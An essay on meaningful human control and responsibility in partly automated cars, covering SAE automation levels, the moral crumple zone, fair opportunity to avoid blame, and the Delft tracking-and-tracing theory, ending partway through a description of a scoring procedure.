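# The Illusion of Meaningful Human Control in Partly Automated Systems: Responsibility, Dignity and the Agency of Users

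## What partial automation is and what it leaves to the user

In partial automation, a system performs a task continuously while a human supervises it and steps in when it fails. The most familiar example is a car that steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway while the driver watches the road, as with Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot. The user (the person who operates or supervises the system, here the driver) does far less physical work than in an ordinary car but still has a duty to notice and deal with trouble. The manufacturer designs and sells the system, writes its instructions, and often changes it later through software updates. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about responsibility when such a car crashes, particularly about whether someone whose main job was to watch had enough control over the car to deserve the blame.

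### The six levels of driving automation

Most of this discussion relies on a scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles. The scale starts from the "dynamic driving task", everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, changing speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel. The levels differ in how they divide this task between the user and the system, and in who takes over when the system cannot carry on.

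| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one doing the steering and the other the speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | User, when alerted |
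| 4, high automation | System, under limited conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a typical human could drive | System | System |

Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's automation level, because it acts only for an instant and does not change the driver's job. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, is Level 1. Adding continuous steering makes the system Level 2. At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. A car can have features at several levels, so the level at any given time depends on which feature is running.

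SAE International assigns these roles by design and instruction, whatever people do in practice. Under its scheme, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the user who stands ready to take over. The manufacturer declares a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify the declaration. It describes the levels as technical rather than legal, and as descriptive rather than normative.

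The term "driver" in a Level 2 car describes what the manufacturer expects of a person. That person may be unable to meet the expectation, and a court may not hold them to it. A Level 2 driver always has nominal control, meaning control that a rule, contract or manual assigns to a person whether or not they can exercise it.

### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

Levels 2 and 3 can look identical from the driver's seat, because in both the car steers, keeps its speed and brakes for the traffic ahead. They differ in who has to watch the road. A Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to handle those. SAE International calls this "supervise", which means monitoring the system, correcting it when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving.

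A Level 3 user need only be "receptive". SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain how this differs from monitoring. Someone can hear the alarm and leave the building without having monitored it beforehand. Similarly, a Level 3 user can stop watching the road as long as they respond when the system alerts them or when the vehicle has an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre. The system must detect that it is reaching its limits, alert the user in good time, and generally keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards.

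The Level 2 driver has no comparable protection and must be able to take over the whole task immediately. *Levels of Automation*, from the American carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, concludes that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

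Who is supposed to spot an obstacle therefore depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 it is the system, so a user who received no alert has an obvious answer to a charge of negligence. At Level 2 it is the driver, and the system's failure to react may not even count as a fault in the car. SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, and excludes temporary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that come from the inherent limits of its design. A Level 2 system can therefore drive towards an obstacle without reacting and still be working as its manufacturer intended. This could surprise a buyer who learns it after a crash, though the manual may well have covered it.

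### Sharing, trading and supervising

SAE International strongly discourages describing driving automation in terms of who "has control". The word means one thing to an engineer designing a feedback loop and other things in law, and saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. The warning is fair, but the word is hard to avoid, and qualifying it carefully prevents most of the confusion. Operational control is direct control of what the system does at the moment, such as by steering or braking.

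In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing from trading as ways for a human and a machine to divide operational control. Under shared control, both work on the same task at the same time. Some lane-keeping systems, for example, apply a gentle turning force to the steering wheel while the driver also steers. Under traded control, they take turns at the same task. For example, the driver presses a button to hand the steering over to the car and takes it back later. A car can combine the two, with shared steering and traded speed.

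When a human and a machine trade control, the human's role between turns at manual operation is supervisory control. The machine runs the process, and the human monitors it, adjusts it now and then, and takes over when necessary. A driver whose Level 2 car is steering and braking is mostly in this position. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) lists the move from active control to passive supervision among the new functions that automation creates for people. "New" seems the right word, because supervising a car is a different task from driving it rather than a lighter version of it.

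Under SAE International's scheme, a Level 2 system must disengage as soon as the driver wants it to, so the driver can brake or steer at any time. The driver therefore keeps operational control, but for long stretches does not use it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "control". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reprints in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He blamed the winter storms, but the courts found him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. Hart used one word for several relations, but the reader hardly notices because they all involve the same man.

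With automated systems they come apart more easily. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme for the purpose and separate four senses:

- Role responsibility is having the tasks and duties that go with a position, as a driver has the duty to watch the road.
- Causal responsibility is having contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues set the bar low. A party qualifies if what it did was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome, so one crash can have many causes and there is no need to pick the main one.
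- Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.
- Moral responsibility is deserving praise or blame.

Blame requires more than causation. According to Johnson, people are typically blameworthy when they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do (or failed to do something they should have done), and thereby caused harm. A driver who runs a stop sign and causes a collision because of a heart attack may deserve no blame.

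Suppose a Level 2 car veers out of its lane because of a faulty steering sensor and hits a motorcyclist. The driver was watching the road and grabbed the wheel at once, but too late. An engineer at the sensor's supplier had seen the flaw in tests and deleted the results. The car's manufacturer had checked every sensor as thoroughly as anyone could.

The driver had the role responsibility of supervising the car and fulfilled it. The driving system turned the wheels, so it was causally responsible. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can have tasks and cause things, but it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a legal person. The engineer is to blame. The manufacturer may be liable under a rule of strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if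 it did everything possible to make the product safe.

Each of the four kinds of responsibility has a different bearer here, although causal responsibility is less cleanly separated than the others. The engineer's deceit was also a cause of the crash, since the engineer would not deserve blame for the crash otherwise. The driver's decision to switch the system on was a cause too, by the low bar just described. Writers also differ on how far liability depends on causation. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a condition of both moral responsibility and liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their scheme, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The usual example is an employer who has to pay for an employee's negligence.

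A crash can also leave one of these places empty. If there had been no deceit and nobody could have known about the flaw, the motorcyclist would be just as badly hurt, but it would be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. This is a responsibility gap, a case in which blame seems appropriate but no one meets the conditions for it. According to Burton and colleagues, the gap arises because people can be involved in causing an outcome without having the robust control over it that moral accountability requires. They distinguish it from a liability gap, in which the injured bear the loss because nobody else is liable to compensate them. One gap can exist without the other. For example, if strict liability makes the manufacturer pay the motorcyclist, there is no liability gap, but there may still be no one to blame.

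### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The term "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons, and it reflects the idea that a person can be formally in charge of a machine without really controlling it. In 2013 the British government assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, objected that a human sets the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is not enough. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack, which would require adequate information about the target and the context, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes, Article 36's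 managing partner. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, gave the best-known illustration, in which a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without understanding what is happening, has no substantive control. Heather Roff has since insisted, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that the phrase always referred to the processes and rules by which humans govern the use of weapons, and never to direct physical control.

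The phrase "meaningful human control" spread from weapons to medicine, driverless vehicles and AI in general, as Wood records, even as negotiators at the United Nations moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". For cars, the existing rule is that the driver is always responsible and must intervene immediately if necessary. Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, find this rule one-sided. They ask instead that the vehicle's behaviour follow human reasons (tracking) and that some human oversee it and answer for it (tracing). That human might be the driver, someone in a control centre or the people who designed the car. In this wider use, meaningful human control is control good enough to keep a system responsive to human reasons and to make some human rightly responsible for what it does.

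### The standing lorry

One case illustrates all these distinctions. A car with a Level 2 system switched on is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h, and a lorry is standing in its lane 110 metres ahead. The system fails to brake or warn the driver. The manufacturer has instructed the driver, in the manual, to be ready to brake at all times. At its present speed, the car will reach the lorry in about four seconds.

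The car may not have malfunctioned, since the system may be unable to recognise a standing lorry. The brake pedal works, and the driver is free to press it. Responding to the lorry is the driver's job at Level 2, whereas it would have been the system's job if the same car had been running a Level 3 feature.

Role responsibility, then, is easy to assign. But Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be practically achievable for the person who has it, given their capabilities and the support available to them. They give a human's instantaneous takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of a role that fails this test. It is debatable whether the example covers a Level 2 driver, who was supposed to be watching all along and so, on paper, only has to take over the pedals and the wheel. If the car hits the lorry, the driver may deserve the blame, or the manufacturer may have assigned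 the driver control that the driver did not really have.

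## The argument that the user's control is an illusion

The illusion argument takes the driver's side in the case of the standing lorry. It holds that partial automation preserves the appearance of the user's control and responsibility, while much of the power to prevent harm lies with the manufacturer. No single author makes the whole argument. Assembled from several, it runs as follows:

1. Manufacturers and the law give the user the duty to supervise the system and to step in when it fails.
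2. Users often cannot fulfil this duty.
3. The manufacturer helped to create that inability, and knows more about it than the user does.
4. When something goes wrong, people still treat the user as the one who was in control.
5. Therefore users bear more of the responsibility than their control warrants, and this wrongs them.

Level 2 is defined by the driver's duty to supervise the system, and the law enforces that duty by always holding the driver responsible. According to *Which judicial and ethical issues are involved in self-driving vehicles?* by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, this rule usually makes the driver liable for a crash instead of the company that developed or produced the system. The claim that users often cannot fulfil the duty comes mainly from a group of philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology. In *Gaps in the control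 of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that drivers who only monitor become less aware of their situation and react more slowly. Sparrow and Howard, philosophers at Monash University, also expect systems that rely on human supervision to be dangerous in the hands of ordinary drivers.

The premise about the manufacturer draws partly on *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, in which Banks, Shaw and Large criticise how companies name and market these systems. It also draws on *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, in which Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) say that drivers struggle to do what car companies expect of them partly because the same companies promote overoptimistic beliefs. The premise about blame comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019). She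 also reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in difficult situations, so at least one developer knew about the problem early.

The first four claims are factual and the conclusion is moral, so the argument needs a principle to connect them. The usual candidate is that people deserve blame for failing to fulfil a duty only if they had a fair opportunity to do so.

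### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology. Her two main examples are a nuclear accident and a plane crash.

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automatic systems shut the reactor down, as intended. But a relief valve jammed open, so cooling water drained away, and backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators faced many alarms. No instrument directly showed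 the level of the cooling water, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

The operators controlled the pumps, and their decision made the accident much worse. They had no control over the design of the instruments, or over the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. But news reports focused on the operators. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant and called for better control-room design, but concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor. In a television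 documentary twenty years later, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that would stall the plane. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick and raised the nose, the opposite of what a stall requires. His colleague pushed his forward, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned,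 so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

These pilots had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because they were flying the plane by hand and began with enough height and time to recover. Elish accepts this, but argues that automation had left them badly prepared, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses. French investigators cited the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, training and the crew's responses, but American headlines focused on the crew. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

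Elish finds the same tendency in American aviation rules. The pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. SAE International's narrow definition of "system failure" has a similar effect for Level 2 cars.

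These rules help to explain how a moral crumple zone differs from an ordinary scapegoat. Other people choose a scapegoat, who may have had nothing to do with the harm. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the operator was the last person to touch the controls and the operator's error may be the only failure that counts under the rules. Operators have usually done something wrong, as they did at Three Mile Island, so blaming them may involve no false accusation. Since the blame attaches to a role, one can often tell before an accident who is likely to receive it.

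### Fair opportunity

Blaming the operator is unfair only if blame has conditions that the operator did not meet. H. L. A. Hart worked out such conditions for criminal punishment. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, he observed that modern legal systems generally excuse people who broke the law while unconscious, by mistake, under threat or because of certain mental illnesses. Hart denied that the reason is their lack of moral guilt, because many offences, such as breaking a law that protects a state monopoly on road transport, involve no clear moral wrong. It would still be unjust to punish someone who broke that law involuntarily, so the injustice must lie in punishing people for what they did not do voluntarily.

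Nayfeld's *Criminal responsibility* summarises Hart's rule that the state may punish only people who broke the law, had certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. Hart based the rule on liberty and justice rather than utility. *Hart's Combined Theory*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that refusing all excuses might even deter more crime, because people would take more care. Hart would still consider it unfair. The same objection could be made to blaming drivers, whatever their excuse, in order to keep them alert.

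A driver who stops watching the road seldom means to hurt anyone, so the usual charge is negligence. According to Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?*, Hart bases responsibility for negligence on a person's cognitive and volitional capacities to do what the law requires. On this view, inattention alone is no excuse, and a driver who could have paid attention may deserve blame for not doing so.

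The Delft philosophers extend this reasoning from punishment to blame in general, and from crime to driving. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, describes a driver who is willing to take over but has too little time to regain awareness of what is happening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that someone can be "in the loop" in this way without being in control, and that it may be unfair to hold people responsible if they don't have the relevant capacity and opportunity.

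They argue that a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips this check may be to blame for a later collision. But designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult. If the pilot could not act well through no fault of their own, the designers may be responsible.

Drivers would have trouble making an equivalent check. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports a discussion with eleven Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand their cars' assistance systems. The examiners did not want to add monitoring to driving lessons, since monitoring takes extensive training and personal characteristics that not everyone has.

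Mecacci and colleagues state that road users who had no fair opportunity to meet their obligations have diminished, but not necessarily eliminated, responsibility and blameworthiness for an accident. This principle has little bearing on compensation, because liability can arise without blame.

### The gap in control in three crashes

Calvert and colleagues looked for this mismatch between duty and ability in three crashes. In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the trailer of a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. In Arizona in March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian. In California in May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. In each case, the car failed to deal with the obstacle and the driver did not compensate.

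There seems to have been no gap in operational control, because the cars were steering and braking and their drivers could take over at any moment, whether or not they were ready. Calvert and colleagues therefore applied the two conditions of meaningful human control. The cars failed the tracking condition because they did not brake when any reasonable person would have wanted them to.

The cars failed the tracing condition too, because nobody both understood the system and recognised that they might have to answer for it. Drivers could be expected to know they might have to answer for a crash, but they probably misjudged the system's abilities and their own ability to react. Designers evidently knew the system's limits, since the manufacturers told drivers to watch for them, but companies used disclaimers to avoid answering for the results. Calvert and colleagues call the result a gap in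 control, in which the car depends on a driver who lacks the capacity to intervene.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence from the crashes is weak. The official report on the California crash had not yet appeared, so Calvert and colleagues relied on police statements in the press. They list the driver's state as unknown in both Tesla crashes and infer the drivers' inability from general research on monitoring. A disclaimer is also weak evidence of what designers think about their responsibility, because it records a company's legal position. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that a human driving manually might not have prevented these crashes either.

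### What the manufacturer controls

The case for shifting responsibility towards the manufacturer does not depend on those three drivers. It can also start from the decisions that a manufacturer makes and a user cannot:

- Design: the manufacturer chooses the sensors and decides how the software responds to them. In the Florida crash the sensors did not detect the trailer, yet investigators found that the system was working as designed.
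- Limits of use: the manufacturer decides on which roads and at what speeds the system is meant to work, and whether the software enforces those limits or the manual merely states them.
- Interface: the manufacturer decides which warnings the driver receives. Uber's test car had no alert to tell its driver that braking was necessary.
- Updates: the manufacturer can change how the car drives after the sale. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that makes a vehicle more cautious, with a lower top speed and a larger distance from other vehicles.
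- Crash data: the manufacturer decides what the car records. Data from the Tesla in the Florida crash confirmed that Autopilot was on.
- Contract terms: the manufacturer writes the manual and the disclaimers that tell the driver to stay attentive.
- Product name: the manufacturer chooses what to call the system. Critics whom Banks and colleagues cite think that "Autopilot" suggests a car that can drive itself.

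The user decides whether to buy the car, when to switch the system on and whether to keep watching. These decisions matter, but the user often relies on information from the manufacturer, which can be inconsistent. According to Banks and colleagues, a Tesla service representative told the researcher Mica Endsley that the car's automated systems were 100% reliable. But when questions of liability arose, Tesla stressed that the version of Autopilot in use at the time of the Florida crash was still in beta testing.

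However, manufacturers, especially in Europe, need approval from public authorities before their vehicles reach the road. Calvert and colleagues suggest that these authorities may share the responsibility.

### Three things called an illusion

The word "illusion" suggests that someone has a false belief, but writers on this subject apply the idea to situations that differ in who believes what.

Users may have false beliefs about the car or about themselves. Santoni de Sio describes drivers who overestimate the system and fail to intervene when they should, which he calls overdelegation. Other drivers may know the system's limits but wrongly assume that they could take over in time. Only this second group has an illusion of control in the ordinary sense, since someone who trusts the car completely may not think they are controlling it. Better information might correct either mistake, but it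 would not make anyone react faster.

The public may overestimate how much control users had when it reads that pilots or operators caused an accident. This false belief is Elish's main subject. She writes about cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

The law may also assume that the user is in control. A rule that drivers are always responsible for safety applies whether or not anyone believes that drivers can always intervene. A judge could accept all the research on attention and still have to apply the rule. The assumption is closer to a legal fiction than to an illusion, and telling people that drivers cannot always intervene would not remove it.

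But false beliefs can reinforce the legal rule. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A driver who wrongly accepts all the blame might never ask whether the car was defective.

The illusion argument can succeed even if the driver has no false belief about being in control. Suppose a driver has read the research on monitoring and expects to miss a sudden hazard sooner or later, but drives a Level 2 car because an employer provides it. If this driver had no real chance of stopping in time, blaming them for a crash is as unfair as blaming a driver who was misled. Misleading a driver would be a further wrong, relevant to the separate complaint that the arrangement offends the driver's dignity.

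### Selected cases and limited control

Elish chose her two accidents because they illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. She offers a counterexample herself, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians escaped most of the blame, and lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests several reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. Patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, and the machine had plainly not done what its designers intended.

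These limits make the concept more useful. It leads one to expect misplaced blame when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, when the operator could see that something was wrong, and when the machine worked as designed. Many crashes of Level 2 cars fit that description. Elish first posted the paper in April 2016, a month before the fatal crash in Florida, so she did not invent the concept to fit such crashes. But the operators and pilots she discusses were trained professionals at work, and she relies mostly on news coverage. Finding out how often drivers take more than their share of the blame requires experiments and court records.

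The other difficulty is that limited control is still control. Banks and colleagues cite a prediction that drivers will have "none of the control but all of the accountability". This is an exaggeration, because a Level 2 driver can always brake and can choose not to switch the system on. In the Florida crash, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although it displayed an instruction to keep them there when Autopilot was activated. It's hard to say from this whether the driver could not pay attention or did not try to. The illusion argument applies only if inability was at least part of the reason.

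A defender of the argument can reply that its conclusion is only that responsibility should match control, so having a little control does not justify taking nearly all the blame. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion a matter of degree, and how much control the driver has depends on the period considered. If the driver approaching the standing lorry looks up two seconds before impact, it is probably too late to stop. Whether that excuses the driver depends on whether people can keep watching the road for half an hour while a machine drives.

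## Meaningful human control as responsiveness to human reasons

On a common view, the driver approaching the standing lorry is in control because the brake pedal works. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 treat control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. The Delft philosophers reject this view because they think people can control a machine without operating it, and can lack the control that matters for responsibility even with both hands on the wheel. They reached this position by taking a theory about persons and adapting it to machines.

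### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person must have guidance control over an action to be responsible for it. A person has guidance control if the mechanism in them that produces the action, such as deliberation or a craving, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Responding to reasons is a fairly relaxed requirement. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the mechanism must lead the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on some of them in some circumstances. A drug addict with irresistible desires fails this test, because they would take the drug whatever the reasons to stop. A smoker who lights up against their better judgement, but would never do so next to a petrol pump, passes it and is still in control, despite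 acting badly.

The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own addresses outside interference. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives drugs, brainwashing and manipulation by another person as examples of influences that can reduce responsibility. A manipulated person might reason well from aims that someone else has planted.

### Tracking and tracing

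Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) apply guidance control to a system instead of a person. By "system" they mean more than the car. It includes the driver, the road and its signs, and the laws and institutions that govern traffic. Both parts of guidance control have a counterpart:

- Responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people.
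- Ownership becomes tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does.

The Delft group cares more about whether a machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons than about the causal link between controller and machine that engineers usually look for. A car that slows down for the speed limit outside a school is responding to the reasons of legislators who have never seen the car. This kind of control is real but indirect, and several people can have it at once.

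A driver with a hand on the wheel can still fail the tracing condition, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues require both theoretical knowledge of the system and the practical skill to use it. Drivers are not well placed to control the car if they have read that it can miss stationary vehicles but cannot spot such a miss in time, or if they have excellent reflexes but believe that it brakes for everything.

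Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about how much a person must understand a system, so that it can fit different technologies. He asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves or whether one needs an expert's knowledge of its inner logic. He discusses a manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant because an accredited computer program recommended it. The program turns out to be biased, but Herbert had good reason to trust it and no access to its reasoning. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the program made it. A driver whose car ignored a lorry is in a similar position, except that the manual told the driver to expect mistakes.

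Tracking and tracing are both matters of degree. Santoni de Sio and colleagues decline to say how much control makes someone responsible, or how responsible it makes them, because they think the answer depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. Their theory can therefore show that a driver had poor control, but not how much of the blame the driver deserves.

### From the next turn of the wheel to the values of a society

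A driver has many reasons at once, and several can explain the same movement of the car. Veluwenkamp quotes an example from the Delft philosophers in which a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, wants to get home, and plans to go to bed early in order to work well the next day.

The Delft group arranges such reasons on a "proximity scale". Simple intentions that closely precede the car's movement, such as the intention to brake, are at the near end. Plans such as getting home safely are further away. The norms and values of a society, which affect the car through laws, road signs and design standards, are at the far end. The scale extends a model by the psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into three levels. As Calvert and colleagues explain, the strategic level covers planning the trip, the tactical level covers manoeuvres, and the operational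 level covers the car's physical movement at any moment. Michon's model describes one driver, and the proximity scale adds designers, regulators and everyone else whose reasons might shape what the car does.

On this scale, dual-mode vehicles, which a person can drive manually or hand over to automation, respond very well to near reasons. They turn when the driver turns the wheel and slow down when the driver brakes. The Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash would also have slowed down if its driver had braked. But the driver had a more distant reason too, which was to arrive alive, and the car responded poorly to that. Besides missing the trailer, it had no good way of dealing with a driver who was not ready to step in, such as gradually slowing down and stopping at the side of the road when he failed to respond to its requests for attention.

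On this analysis, better automation can increase meaningful control, and more intervention by the driver does not always do so. Whether this favours full automation is a separate question.

The Delft philosophers also sketch a rule under which future cars would respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one story, Lucy is driving manually in thick fog and does not see a wrecked car in her lane. Her car takes over and swerves, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to keep going straight. In another, John sees an accident and wants to drive past it. His car stops, locks him out of the controls and tells him to go and help, because the duty to rescue takes priority over his plan for the evening.

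Most people would be grateful for Lucy's car but may find John's intolerable. Those who proposed it say they are not necessarily advocating cars like it. The proximity scale orders reasons by distance, but a society still has to decide which should take priority.

### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp thinks the problem starts earlier, with the word "reason", which can mean two things. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

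The Delft papers usually describe reasons as intentions, plans and goals, which suggests motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. An addict acts on motivating reasons but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

The example of the stationary lorry supports this argument. A driver who has not seen the lorry intends to continue at 100 km/h, and a car that tracked only this intention would hit it. The lorry itself is the reason to brake, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A defender of the Delft view could reply that the driver also has a general plan to arrive safely, and that the car could brake to serve this plan. That reply works for most drivers most of the time, since few want to crash. It fails for a driver who does want to crash, and in that case it seems better for the car to respond to the facts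 than to the driver's intentions.

Making cars follow only good reasons would go too far. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. Despite the excellent reasons against the trip, it is far from obvious that the car should refuse, because some bad decisions are a person's own to make.

Veluwenkamp's other objection is that we cannot use tracking to identify who is responsible. Some reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everybody. Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are like this. For them, the fact that an act would prevent suffering counts in favour of it no matter who could perform it. Such a reason is as much the driver's as the engineer's, so if a car responds to it, that does not show which of them was in control.

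Veluwenkamp describes three responses open to defenders of the theory. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but then they lose the support of guidance control. Or they can use tracing alone to determine who is responsible and tracking only to judge whether the system behaves as it should. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, which gives up little in the case of partial automation. Everyone on the motorway has a reason to want the car to stop for the lorry, and the dispute between driver and manufacturer is about who understood the danger and who could have done something about it.

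### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a different problem, which he takes from axiology (the theory of value) and decision theory. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against one another and act on the result. But weighing reasons does not always show that one option is best. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better and that they are not exactly equally good either. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination.

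Something similar could happen when a manufacturer decides how readily a car should brake for an object it cannot identify. A cautious setting would prevent some collisions with lorries, but it would also make the car brake sharply for shadows, which is unpleasant and may cause the vehicle behind to run into it. Some settings are plainly bad, but within a certain range the reasons may not favour any one setting over the others.

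Kozlovski argues that neither Veluwenkamp's normative reasons nor the proximity scale solves this problem. Knowing which reasons are good does not help if the good reasons do not determine a choice. The scale ranks reasons by distance, but two reasons can be equally distant.

Decision theorists have suggested several responses. If the difficulty comes from a vague standard, someone can arbitrarily choose a more precise version and apply that. Ruth Chang believes instead that a person can create a new reason for one of the options by committing to it. If she is right, a manufacturer that makes such choices for its customers without telling them may be depriving them of that opportunity. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

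The gap matters more for designing cars than for judging crashes. Few reasons could favour driving into the lorry, so the reasons to brake are about as decisive as any could be.

### Scoring the chain of control

Tracing is easier to apply than tracking because it concerns what particular people know and can do. The Delft project turned it into a scoring procedure called the evaluation cascade. It asks about four aspects of the system, in this order:

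- A, operational control: is anyone or anything actually operating the vehicle?
- B, human involvement: is a human involved?
- C, understanding and ability: can that person understand the system and use it properly?
- D, moral awareness: does that person understand their moral responsibility for it?

The evaluator gives each agent a score on a six-point scale, with 5 as the best score, and keeps the highest score for each aspect. The evaluator then works down from A to D. At each step, the running score is the lower of two numbers: the highest score for the present aspect and the running score from the step before. The running score can therefore fall but never rise. A car that does well on A and B but badly on C cannot recover at D. The final result is the lowest of the four highest scores:

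final score = min(highest A, highest B, highest C, highest D)

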